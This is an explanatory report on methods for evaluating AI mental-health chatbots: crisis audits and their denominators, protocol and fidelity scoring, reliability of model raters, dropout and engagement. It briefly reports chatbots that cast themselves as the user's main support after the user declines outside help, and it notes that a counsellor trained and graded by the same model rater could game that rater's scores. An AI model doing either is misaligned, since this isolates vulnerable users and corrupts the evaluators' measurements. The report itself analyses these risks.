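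The researchers drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to label text, checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers set aside the flagged conversations that the safety classifier had already caught, since those users had seen the banner. Two psychologists reviewed the rest, and a third settled the 11 cases they disagreed on.

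| Step | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| LLM judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Safety classifier had caught | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Clinicians reviewed | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Ash gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| Ash gave none | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three failures concerned self-harm without evidence of suicidal intent. In one, the user made an ambiguous reference to "SH" as the conversation ended. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact a human but gave no hotline number until two sessions later. The third user, who later wrote that the urge to cut had gone away, had received crisis resources a week before the conversation and received them again three days after it. The January version of the paper calls these "edge cases", while a later revision by Stamatis and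 colleagues counts all three as false negatives.

The audit covers only some kinds of crisis event. It did not look for users who had lost touch with reality or were threatening other people. The judge's instructions also exclude some talk of self-harm, such as urges that the user is resisting with coping strategies. A clinician could reasonably want to know about those users too.

### Which conversations belong in the denominator?

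The same three failures give very different rates depending on the denominator. Dividing them by all 20,000 conversations gives 0.015%. This fairly describes how rarely a conversation contained a known failure, but it is low mainly because most conversations contained no crisis. If Ash attracted thousands of new users who only wanted help with exam nerves, the rate would fall even if Ash handled crises no better.

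The three failures are 0.38% of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. In *Chatbot Safety*, the psychiatrist Thomas Insel repeats this figure and calls the data reassuring. But the 800 include 264 conversations in which clinicians found no risk, so a judge that raised more false alarms would lower the rate and make Ash look safer. The judge flagged 318 of September's flagged conversations only once or twice in four attempts, and none of the three failures was among them. If the researchers had required at least three flags in both months, they would have had 482 flagged conversations and the same three failures, a rate of 0.62%.

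The three failures are 3.75% of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed. This is how often the conversational model failed when it was the only protection left. Of the three rates, it is also the closest to the researchers' definition of their main measure, which is the share of clinician-confirmed conversations in which neither the banner nor the model provided crisis resources. However, the "end-to-end failure rate" they report is 3 in 800.

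For a user in danger, the most relevant rate would be the share of all real crises in which Ash provided nothing. This rate can't be calculated exactly from the audit, because clinicians never checked the 456 conversations that the classifier flagged. If all 456 were real crises, there would be 536 known crises and a failure rate of 0.56%. If half were false alarms, the rate would be about 1%. Both figures are well below 3.75%, so dividing by the 80 overstates the failure rate of Ash as a whole, while dividing by the 20,000 understates it.

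### Conversations that nobody reviewed

Statisticians call a study partially verified when experts check only some of the cases, usually those a test has already flagged. In the January audit, clinicians read none of the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag. If both the judge and Ash missed a suicidal user, the audit recorded the conversation as having no problems. The sample therefore contained at least three failures under the reviewers' definition, and the failure rate of 0.015% is a lower bound. The other two rates could rise or fall, because finding more crises would also increase their denominators.

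The audit's criteria for review were also narrower in December than in September. In September, a conversation went to review if it was flagged in at least one of four attempts and the classifier had not caught it. Clinicians found no risk in 231 of the 276 conversations they read, and the researchers decided that they could not keep up with so many false alarms, so in December they required at least three flags. The fall from 576 flagged conversations to 224 is mostly due to this change, since September would have had 258 under the December rule. The fall from three failures to none is harder to interpret. The new rule would not have hidden September's three failures, but it could have hidden others in December, and the fall may also be chance.

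A random sample of unflagged conversations would show whether the judge was missing anything. If clinicians read 600 of the 19,200, each would represent 32, so a single failure among them would suggest about 32 in total, ten times as many as the audit found. For their later revision, Stamatis and colleagues drew 600 conversations at random from all 20,000, flagged or not, and clinicians read them without knowing what the judge or classifier had decided.

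The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six of the 600 conversations (1%). Under the December rule, the judge had flagged all six and raised five false alarms, so about 55% of its flags were right. Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. This is good evidence that the audit did not overlook failures on a very large scale, but the sample size makes it look stronger than it is, because 594 of the conversations contained no crisis and could not show how Ash handles one. With no failures in 600, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 0.5% of all conversations, or 100 in the full 20,000. With only six crises, the 95% interval for the judge's sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

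Stamatis and colleagues use that interval to estimate that the full sample contained between 3 and about 5.5 failures. They assume that Ash did as well in the crises the judge missed as in those it caught. This may be too optimistic, because the judge and Ash are both language models, and a hint too subtle for one may have been too subtle for the other.

The difficulty also affects more closely supervised studies. Clinicians in the Sona study looked for missed crises in the conversations of participants who had reported suicidal thoughts or already set off an alert, and found none. But they did not search other participants' conversations, and Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how many disclosures their system missed. Reviewing transcripts also cannot count crises that happened after a user had left.

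### Audits and small test sets

Most chatbot safety tests use a short list of prompts written by researchers. Stamatis and colleagues argue that these lists are too small to reveal rare failures and too simple to represent how people talk about suicide. One Ash user had devised a code that a researcher would be unlikely to think of testing, in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger, with red meaning "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not flag it, but the conversational model recognised the meaning and gave crisis resources. Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) also note in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* that people often disclose risk indirectly. They add that an earlier chatbot, Amanda, identified risk in only a minority of the cases that a human reader did.

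Test sets also stop being informative once every model passes them. SimpleSafetyTests is a set of plainly unsafe requests on which GPT-4 once scored 89%. When Stamatis and colleagues ran it, Ash and all the general-purpose models they tested scored close to 100%.

These are good reasons to audit real conversations, but a test set can change one detail while holding everything else constant. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a fictional 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. None of 16 responses contained a crisis message when the description included normal clinical findings, but all 16 did when the researchers removed those findings. An audit would need two nearly identical patients to discover that fault. In their revision, Stamatis and colleagues describe audits as a complement to testing before release, not a substitute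 for it. That seems right, because an audit finds a failure only after a user has experienced it.

### Is a hotline number a good response?

The Ash audit counts a response as a success if the user received crisis resources. This criterion is easy to check and resembles a California requirement, in force since January 2026, that companion chatbots refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. But Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, writes that there is little evidence that displaying a hotline number helps. In the one study of uptake he knew of, about a third of users said they would follow through, and nobody verified how many called.

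Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested how chatbots respond when a user turns down a suggestion to seek outside help. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general-purpose chatbots from eight companies. Each began with a statement of suicidal thoughts, ranging from a wish not to wake up to an intention to die that day. Whenever the chatbot suggested outside help, the scripted user refused, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The scripted user then changed the subject to medieval history.

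All 17 chatbots would have done almost perfectly on a hotline measure. They recommended outside help in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations, nearly always with a specific resource. Once the refusals began, the chatbots differed widely. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. In all five available comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner.

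The most persistent chatbot was not necessarily the best. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies during the refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 asked in all of its replies but urged outside help in only 2.6% of them. After the change of subject, it suggested outside help again in 76% of conversations. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could discourage someone from turning to other people. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 173 (2%) asked what was stopping them, a question that suicide prevention trainers teach the public to ask.

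The simulated user gave the same refusals in the same order every time, and the researchers tested the models without the extra instructions and safety features that companies may add to their apps. Nepal and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, since someone who is given the same phone number ten times may finally call it or may close the app.

Their results nevertheless make the success rate in the Ash audit harder to interpret. A conversation in which Ash gave the 988 number, the user refused and Ash moved on would count as a success. The conversation in which Ash got a user to promise to contact a human counted as a failure, though it may have done more good. Raters can score a response in more detail by checking each step of a crisis protocol, but a transcript doesn't show what the user did after the conversation. To learn whether a response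 helped, researchers would have to contact users later and ask whether they had spoken to anyone. This can be hard. In the earlier group of the Sona study, clinicians emailed crisis resources to 56 people who had not answered the phone, and two replied.

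## How is adherence to a protocol scored?

A counsellor should do more in a crisis than give out a hotline number. To judge the rest of its response, raters compare its replies with a written protocol and report its adherence, meaning how closely the replies follow the protocol. Researchers also use "adherence" in other senses. It can mean delivering a therapy in recognisable form, which is also called treatment fidelity, or running a trial with the participants, questions and analyses that the research team planned. Some app researchers use it to mean how much participants use the program.

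Readers can check adherence to the trial plan without a rating scale, by comparing the registered plan with the published report and listing the differences. These differences matter for safety because they can alter a count even when the counsellor has stayed the same, as with the stricter review rule in the Ash audit and the new entry rules in the Sona study. Readers can allow for those two changes only because both teams disclosed them.

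### Scoring the response to a crisis

Steenstra and colleagues wrote a four-step crisis protocol for their simulated trial: assess the danger, de-escalate, recommend emergency services, and seek human consultation. If a user has a suicide plan and the means to carry it out, the counsellor should ask whether they are thinking of killing themselves right now. It should then ask them to move away from the means, tell them to call 911 or 988, and alert a human supervisor. If the user is threatening someone else, de-escalating means getting them to move away from that person. If the user has lost touch with reality, the counsellor asks whether they feel safe where they are and whether anyone nearby can help.

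To score a transcript, a rater or a program finds each message that expresses a crisis and checks the reply for the four steps. For example, a user writes that she has a bottle of pills beside her and means to take them tonight. The counsellor asks whether she is thinking of killing herself now and gives her the 988 number. This reply scores two out of four because it assesses the danger and recommends emergency help, but leaves the pills beside her and alerts no human. The Ash audit would have counted it as a success.

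A chatbot's adherence score can depend heavily on how raters treat a step it cannot perform. Steenstra and colleagues require human consultation only "if applicable", and many general-purpose chatbots cannot alert anyone. Such a chatbot can score at most 75% if raters count the missing step as a failure, but 100% if they leave it out. It is fair to leave out a step the chatbot cannot perform, but doing so hides a gap in the user's protection, so a trial should report both figures.

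The other decision is how many replies the counsellor has to complete the steps. Steenstra and colleagues judge only its immediate reply, so a counsellor that asks about suicide and waits for the answer before giving a phone number would score one out of four, even though it may be handling the conversation well. Raters could allow it three or four replies, though some users will leave before the last one. Researchers should set the limit before they read the transcripts.

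An adherence score also needs a denominator, which is the number of times the protocol called for a given step. Suppose counsellor A assesses the danger in 10 of its users' 20 crises, and counsellor B does so in all 5 of its users' crises. A has the higher total, but B followed the protocol more consistently. If only totals were counted, a counsellor could also score higher by upsetting people, because more crises would give it more chances to assess the danger.

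With only five crises, the 95% confidence interval for B's rate runs from 48% to 100%. A's runs from 27% to 73%, so B may not be better. As in the Ash audit, the denominator leaves out crises that nobody detects. Researchers also have to decide whether three suicidal messages from one user in one evening are one crisis or three. If the counsellor follows every step after the first message and ignores the other two, it scores 100% if the messages count as one crisis and 33% if they count as three.

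### Scoring the therapy

Treatment fidelity is harder to score because it concerns a whole conversation. Steenstra and colleagues chose motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit such as heavy drinking. Motivational interviewing has a well-developed scoring method. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) explains how to code a session from a random 20-minute segment. The coder has to know beforehand which change the session is meant to encourage.

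For some of the scores, coders count reflections, which are statements that give back to clients something they have said. A simple reflection adds little, while a complex one adds meaning or emphasis. In one of the manual's examples, a client is angry about someone's third speeding ticket in three months. "You're furious about this" is a simple reflection, and "This is the last straw for you" is a complex one. Coders also count questions, three adherent behaviours (affirming the client's strengths, seeking collaboration and emphasising the client's autonomy) and two non-adherent ones (persuading without permission and confronting).

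The other scores are based on global ratings, in which the coder rates the whole segment from 1 to 5. The technical score averages the ratings for encouraging the client's talk of change and for not dwelling on reasons to stay the same. The relational score averages the ratings for partnership and empathy.

A hypothetical session contains 30 reflections (12 of them complex), 20 questions, 8 adherent behaviours and 2 non-adherent ones. The coder rates it 4 for encouraging talk of change, 3 for not dwelling on talk of staying the same, 4 for partnership and 5 for empathy.

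| Measure | Calculation | Result | "Fair" threshold | "Good" threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections | 12 ÷ 30 | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Reflections to questions | 30 ÷ 20 | 1.5 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Adherent behaviours | 8 ÷ (8 + 2) | 80% | None | None |
| Technical score | (4 + 3) ÷ 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Relational score | (4 + 5) ÷ 2 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

The counsellor rates "good" on the relational score and "fair" on the other measures that have a threshold. It only just reaches "fair" on complex reflections, and would fall below that threshold if a second coder judged one of the 12 to be simple. Moyers and colleagues base their thresholds on expert opinion and say that no data yet support them. They give only totals for adherent and non-adherent behaviours, here 8 and 2, so the 80% is an extra calculation with no official standard.

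Moyers and colleagues wrote their rules for spoken counselling, and some of them work oddly for typed chatbot conversations. Coders count at most one question and one reflection each time the counsellor takes a turn. A chatbot that asks four questions in one long message therefore gets the same count as a therapist who asks one, which inflates its ratio of reflections to questions. Other rules suit chatbots well. General praise such as "You did great!" earns no credit, and coders usually stop counting an affirmation after the counsellor has repeated it two or three times, so a chatbot would gain little by flattering its users.

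### Chatbots on scales made for human therapists

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Raters usually score adherence to it with the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. *Automated Quality Assessment of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Sessions* (2021) describes the scale's 11 codes. Raters give the whole session a score from 0 to 6 on each code, for a maximum total of 66.

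Several teams have used this scale on chatbots. Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress one CBT session each with a chatbot. They compared the chatbot's scores with those of human therapists in 18 earlier studies. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that the sessions lasted 30 minutes and that a second model tracked the time and prompted the chatbot to move to each new phase. The chatbot reached 40 points, the customary threshold for competence, in 30 of the 65 sessions.

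On average, the chatbot scored 38.1 points after adjustment and the human therapists 40.3. The chatbot did better on general skills such as empathy, validation and collaboration, but worse on techniques specific to CBT. It had trouble identifying participants' key beliefs, guiding them to their own conclusions, and adapting the method to each person. Herbener told Dolan that chatbots show promise in following the CBT protocol but may struggle to adapt to individuals. The weak adaptation is the more informative finding, because a second model moves the chatbot from phase to phase and can be expected to keep it to the structure.

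The comparison with human therapists is less reliable than the averages make it look. Herbener and colleagues found no significant difference between the chatbot and the therapists in the six best studies, and the chatbot scored higher in five studies of medium quality. Its lower overall average must therefore come mainly from the other six of the 17 studies compared. The raters were graduate students who knew they were reading a chatbot's sessions, and they used a scale designed for audio or video. The human average is barely above 40, so many human sessions probably miss the threshold too.

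Sebastian Acevedo and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a psychiatrist experienced in CBT, and Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) reports that the psychiatrist consistently scored better. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists* (2025), 75 professionals and trainees took part, but they rated only two transcripts, one from ChatGPT and one from the psychiatrist. With that many raters, the scores for those two conversations can be quite precise, but they don't show how ChatGPT would do in another conversation, and Herbener and colleagues found wide variation from one session to the next.

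Limbic reports a more favourable result in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*. It randomly assigned 227 participants to live sessions with a general-purpose model, the same model with Limbic's added software, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which of the three had conducted the session. Limbic concludes that AI can match or exceed the best therapeutic performance. Random assignment and blind rating make this better evidence about skill than a comparison with old studies, though it comes from the company that sells the software.

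Many researchers make up their own scale instead. Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent*, cite a review of 203 instruments in this field, 73.9% of which had appeared in only one study. They used another new scale in their own study, in which four team members played users with depression or anxiety and rated 816 exchanges from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including safety. Each person rated only the 204 exchanges they had taken part in, so nobody can calculate agreement between raters. Rating single exchanges also misses anything a counsellor failed to do over a whole session.

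### Do human and model raters agree?

Trained raters are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to do the scoring. They check the model against humans, usually with a statistic that allows for luck. If two raters each pass 90% of sessions at random, they will agree on 82% of them without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

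Agreement on 82% of these sessions gives a kappa of 0, and agreement on 95% gives 0.72. *PsychePass* (2026) rated the therapeutic skill of 12 language models and reported a kappa above 0.7 between its method and psychologists. It also used the method to train a model, which then won 62 comparisons with its original version for every 25 it lost. If a trial used the same model rater to train and grade a counsellor, the counsellor could learn to get high scores from that rater, including where the rater was wrong.

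*Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* (Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues, 2026) reports even closer agreement. It uses the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores. Individual humans agreed with each other at 0.866 for motivational interviewing and 0.769 for CBT, while the model agreed with the human consensus at 0.959 and 0.934 respectively.

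The model looks more reliable than the human raters partly because its scores were compared with the average of 16 people's scores, which cancels much of their individual error. A typical human rater compared with such an average would reach about 0.93 for motivational interviewing and 0.87 for CBT, so the model's advantage is small. The benchmark is also modest because only three of the 16 raters were physicians with experience of these therapies. Kamaleddin and colleagues recruited the other 13 through an online panel that required only English as a first language. Each rater read ten sessions per therapy, which is limited evidence for trusting a model to score thousands of real conversations.

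A model can rank sessions in a similar order to a human supervisor and still give them different scores. Riachi, Kamber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Accessible Psychotherapy Training Using AI-Driven Interactive Patient Avatars*, had six models rate 49 transcripts of acceptance and commitment therapy, a relative of CBT, and compared their ratings with those of one human supervisor. All six ranked the sessions in a moderately similar order to the supervisor, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.68. But on a scale from about −36 to 36, GPT-4o mini's scores differed from the supervisor's by an average of 6 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 26.

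If a model's scores are always too high by the same amount, they can still show which of two counsellors follows the protocol more closely, but not whether either follows it closely enough. Researchers who want to apply a threshold therefore need to calibrate the model against several human experts. Riachi and colleagues had only one supervisor, so they could not tell whether a second would have agreed.

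### A faithful counsellor can still be unsafe

Fidelity scales measure how well a counsellor delivers a therapy. They don't cover much of what can go wrong, so a high score doesn't show that the counsellor is safe. In the manual's speeding-ticket example, the client also says "I could just kill her." This is obviously a figure of speech, but if the client meant it, both sample replies would still earn their reflection codes, even though the counsellor doesn't ask in either one whether anyone is in danger.

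Or suppose a man who drinks heavily every day tells an AI counsellor that he is going to stop tonight. The counsellor reflects his reasons, affirms his courage and strengthens his resolve, which earns high marks for motivational interviewing, but it never asks how much he drinks. Sudden withdrawal can cause seizures and sometimes death in people who are physically dependent on alcohol, so he may need to see a doctor before he stops. Moyers and colleagues note that asking a lot of fact-finding questions can lower the partnership rating, so a counsellor that asked about his drinking in detail might score slightly worse.

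In a crisis, the two kinds of adherence can conflict. Telling someone to call 911 right now is advice without an offer of choice, so under the manual's definitions a coder would probably record it as persuasion, a non-adherent behaviour. Raters should score crises separately and leave those passages out of the fidelity score, or a counsellor will lose marks for doing the right thing. They also need to search whole transcripts, because a random 20-minute segment of an hour-long session will usually miss a two-minute crisis.

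High fidelity therefore cannot replace a safety test, and researchers have seldom run one. Cho and colleagues found that none of the 20 studies of counselling chatbots they reviewed had systematically audited the chatbot with high-risk users.

### Does fidelity lead to better outcomes?

In human therapy, the evidence that adherence or competence predicts patients' outcomes is weak. In 2010 Christian Webb, Robert DeRubeis and Jacques Barber pooled 36 studies and found a correlation with outcomes of 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence. Neither was distinguishable from zero, and a correlation of 0.07 accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. Later reviews have found some larger correlations, but they are still small. Steenstra and colleagues add that the evidence linking therapists' skill in role-play to their clients' outcomes is sparse and mixed. This is a problem for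 the many chatbot studies that rely on role-play.

Fidelity may still help patients despite these figures. Trials usually select and train their therapists, so fidelity may vary too little to predict outcomes well. A patient's progress may also affect fidelity, because therapists may depart from the manual when a patient is getting worse and follow it easily when the patient is already improving.

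There is a good case for measuring it anyway, because otherwise nobody knows what a trial tested. Moyers (2003) reported that some studies of motivational interviewing described conversations that blatantly violated its spirit, and that very few randomised trials had checked for this. If a chatbot meant to deliver CBT fails to help, CBT may not work in this form, or the chatbot may never really have delivered it. The same check is useful after a trial, because a drop in fidelity when a company replaces the underlying model would be an early sign that the old results no longer apply.

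In AI counselling too, a high rating for skill does not guarantee greater benefit to users. Clinicians rated Limbic's software highly in one study, but in the company's randomised trial its app reduced anxiety no more than a workbook did. The two studies may have tested different versions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

AI counsellors make the question easier to study because researchers can change a program's instructions, whereas they can hardly instruct a random half of human therapists to deliver the therapy badly. Kamaleddin and colleagues raised a simulated student's average score for motivational interviewing from 1.18 to 3.57 out of 5 by changing only its instructions. A trial could randomly assign volunteers to two versions of a counsellor with identical crisis protections, one more faithful to the therapy than the other, and compare how much their symptoms improve.

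## What counts as dropping out, and is more use a good sign?

Many trial reports give a single dropout rate without explaining what people dropped out of.

Non-uptake means a person assigned to an AI counsellor never opens it. Treatment discontinuation means they start using it and then stop. Study attrition means they don't complete the trial's assessments, whether or not they still use the counsellor. Some people stop using the counsellor because they have recovered. A trial's plan can allow for this, for example by ending treatment once a depression score has stayed low for two weeks.

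### One group, five dropout rates

Suppose a trial gives 100 people an AI counsellor for eight weeks and then sends them a final questionnaire.

| What people did | Answered the questionnaire | Did not answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened the counsellor | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Recovered and stopped, as planned | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Stopped early for other reasons | 26 | 12 | 38 |
| Used it to the end | 38 | 2 | 40 |
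| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Non-uptake is 10% and study attrition is 22%. Of the 90 people who started, 38 stopped early for reasons other than recovery, so treatment discontinuation is 42%. Together with the 10 who never started, they make up the 48% of the whole group who did not get the treatment as planned. At the end, 60% of the whole group were not using the counsellor, including those who had stopped because they recovered. All five rates are correct, and any of them could appear in an abstract as "the dropout rate".

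The exception for recovery is safe only if researchers write the rule beforehand and measure the recovery. Otherwise, they could assume that people who left without explanation had got better.

Real trials often don't report enough for readers to build such a table. Dülsen and Baumeister (2024) reviewed 17 trials in *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents*. They defined dropout as ending treatment prematurely and listed it among the negative effects of treatment. But the figure they could get from every trial was the share of participants lost before the final assessment, which averaged 11.7% in the treated groups and 7.1% in the control groups. It was mostly unclear whether these people had left the study, skipped the assessment or stopped the treatment.

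The difference can be large. In one of the 17 trials, which tested a depression course for teenagers in Hong Kong, only 7 of 130 participants (5.4%) dropped out, but the median participant completed three of the ten modules.

People can also stay in a treatment but avoid the hardest part of it. *Does remote match reality?* compared a self-help app for panic disorder with face-to-face therapy and found similar dropout rates of 19.3% and 14.5%. App users did well on the lessons that explain panic. But only 56.4% completed the minimum of five exercises that involved bringing on their symptoms or facing situations they feared, and a quarter recorded no exercises.

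### Attrition in trials of conversational agents

*Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 41 randomised trials. It measured study attrition, meaning the share of people who did not complete the assessment at the end of the intervention. In the groups that got a conversational agent, attrition averaged 21.8% (95% confidence interval 16.7% to 27.4%). It averaged 18.1% in the 26 trials that lasted up to eight weeks and 26.6% in the 15 longer ones.

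These averages are a poor guide to any single trial. Five of the short trials lost nobody from the treated group, and another lost 71%. Real differences between trials, rather than chance, accounted for 94% of the variation in their results (I², a measure of heterogeneity). Jabir and colleagues attribute this variation to differences in symptoms, interventions and participants, and suggest that researchers plan to lose about a third of their sample.

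People with a conversational agent were somewhat more likely to leave than people in the control groups. The odds ratio was 1.28, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.48. If 21.8% of the treated group leave, that ratio implies about 17.9% of controls. (Jabir and colleagues label these figures as log odds ratios, but they treat 1 as no difference, which only makes sense for ordinary odds ratios.)

The difference is clearer in long trials, where the ratio was 1.33 (1.08 to 1.65), than in short ones, where it was 1.22 (0.99 to 1.50). The abstract reports higher attrition with conversational agents in short trials too, but the main text reports similar rates because the interval just includes 1. Removing one outlier, a 2017 trial of Woebot, raises the ratio for short trials to 1.27, and the interval then excludes 1.

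The choice of control group may explain much of this. In short trials with a waitlist, the odds of leaving were 1.52 times as high in the treated group as in the control group. In short trials with an active control, the ratio was 0.96, or practically no difference. People on a waitlist have little to do except answer questionnaires, and they usually get the treatment if they stay. An active control group has a workbook or another app to use, and can tire of it just as the treated group can tire of the treatment.

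In the long trials, about a fifth of participants left when a human was also involved, compared with about a third when the agent worked alone. But the human support didn't necessarily make people use the agent more. In most of these trials, the agent was an addition to ordinary therapy and the therapists had no instructions about it, so patients may have stayed for the therapist. One trial with both guided and unguided groups found no significant difference in how long people spent with the agent. When Jabir and colleagues analysed short and long trials together, the difference in attrition was no longer significant.

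Jabir and colleagues' findings on other features are open to similar doubt. They compared attrition across 18 features, separately for short and long trials. With 36 comparisons, about two would look significant by chance even if none of the features mattered. For example, long trials whose agent included a symptom tracker lost 16% of the treated group, against 33% for those without, but in short trials the tracker made no difference.

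The evidence is also old. Jabir and colleagues searched in June 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and 29 of their 41 trials tested rule-based agents.

### Uptake, adherence and attrition in app trials

More recent figures exist for mental health apps in general. In November 2025, Claudia Liu and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 79 randomised trials of depression and anxiety apps in *JAMA Psychiatry*. They treated uptake, adherence and attrition separately, and Psychiatric News' *Smartphone Apps for Anxiety, Depression Show High Uptake, Moderate Adherence* (2025) explains how they defined each. AJMC's *Addressing Uptake, Adherence, and Attrition in Mental Health Apps* (2025) gives the prediction intervals, the ranges where the rate in a new, similar trial would probably fall.

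| Measure | What it counts | Average | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake | Opened the app at least once | 92.4% | 48.4% to 99.4% |
| Adherence | Did the minimum the trial required | 61.8% | 53.2% to 69.7% |
| Attrition | Missed the assessment after treatment | 18.6% | 2.4% to 68.3% |
| Later attrition | Missed a later follow-up | 28.4% | 3.0% to 83.7% |

In a trial with the average rates, about 81 of every 100 participants would answer the questionnaire after treatment, but only 62 would have done the required minimum of the treatment. At least 19 would therefore have answered without having done that minimum. The true gap may be wider, because only a quarter of the trials reported adherence and, as Psychiatric News points out, trials with low adherence may be less likely to report it.

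Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with control groups as Jabir and colleagues. App users were 1.49 times as likely to drop out as people on a waitlist, although the prediction interval ran from 0.34 to 6.48, so a new trial could easily show the opposite. Dropout did not differ significantly between app users and active controls. A larger analysis of 169 app trials, *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, found average dropout of 28.0% in the app groups and 23.7% in the comparison groups. That gap of about four percentage points is close to what Jabir and colleagues' odds ratio implies.

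Different definitions of dropout can produce similar averages. *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions* reviewed 23 studies and reported a median of 18.4% for loss to follow-up and 18.7% for not completing the intervention. Not every study reported both figures, so the similar medians aren't evidence that the people lost to follow-up were the same people who didn't complete the intervention.

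### Measuring how much people use a counsellor

Researchers measure engagement by counting messages, words, minutes, active days or completed modules. They can also record whether people come back after a gap. Each measure has limitations. A user who writes in short bursts sends more messages than one who writes the same words in a single paragraph. A message count also doesn't show whether someone sent 300 messages over twenty evenings or in one sleepless weekend. Minutes are hard to measure in text chats because people leave the app open while they do other things, and free conversation has no modules to count.

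Some of these measures overlap so much that it hardly matters which one researchers choose. In a pilot study of Ash, minutes and words had a correlation of 0.96 after a log transformation, which reduces the influence of extreme users. Active days and words had a correlation of 0.71, so the number of days adds some information.

A user's return after a gap is especially hard to interpret. She may have relapsed, or she may have learned where to find help and used it again when she needed it. A measure that treats any two weeks without use as discontinuation would count her as a dropout in both cases.

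Companies usually report retention, such as the share of people who still open an app 30 days after installing it. Attrition in a trial is the share of people assigned to a group who fail to answer the researchers' survey, so low retention doesn't necessarily mean high attrition. A user who recovers, deletes the app and fills in the final survey lowers retention without adding to attrition. Someone who opens the app every night but ignores the researchers' emails raises both.

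Trial participants also differ from ordinary users because they have volunteered and often get reminders, payment or calls from staff. ConsultantLive's *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* reports that 78.5% of the trials in Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis included some human contact. It also cites uptake as low as 2% outside trials in some countries, compared with 92.4% in trials. Low attrition in a trial is therefore weak evidence that the public will keep using the product.

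### Does more use bring more benefit?

If an AI counsellor works, people who use it more should benefit more, at least up to a point. The Ash pilot, which followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to a year, seems to support this. Slingshot AI funded the pilot, and three of the five authors were current or former employees. Average depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell from 15.5 at the start to 10.8 among the 217 people who answered at week six.

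Of the 299 participants, 159 answered at ten weeks, 197 at six months and 185 at a year. Attrition was 47% at ten weeks but 34% at six months, because some people who missed the earlier assessment came back. The 299 include only people who completed at least one follow-up assessment, so these figures leave out anyone who dropped out before completing one.

The researchers combined active days, minutes and words into one engagement score and compared it with the change in symptoms over each two-week period. Their headline finding was that greater engagement went with better outcomes. The detailed results are less simple. The researchers had sorted participants by how their symptoms and social lives changed over time, and the association with depression differed between the groups:

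- Among the 37% whom they classed as improving, people one standard deviation higher in engagement improved by about 0.5 points more on the PHQ-9 per fortnight.
- Among the 6% who improved rapidly, the difference was about 2 points.
- Among the other 57%, the non-responders, heavier users improved by 0.8 points *less*.

These associations nearly cancel out when weighted by group size. The sorting is also a problem because it used the same symptom scores that engagement was supposed to explain. The finding is closer to "among people who got better, heavier users got better faster" than to "using Ash more makes people better".

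Even a strong, consistent association would not show whether using Ash caused people to improve. Ash may have helped the people who used it more. But people who were already improving may have had more energy to write, or liked the app because they felt better. Free time or motivation could also have increased both use and recovery. Many participants were also having other treatment, with 37% taking psychiatric medication and 24% in psychotherapy. Non-responders may have used the app more during a bad fortnight, which would make heavy use look harmful even if it comforted them.

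The pilot also had no control group, and many people who join a study at a low point would have felt better six weeks later anyway. Even a control group would not have settled the question about use, because people would have been randomly assigned to get the app or not, but not to how much they used it.

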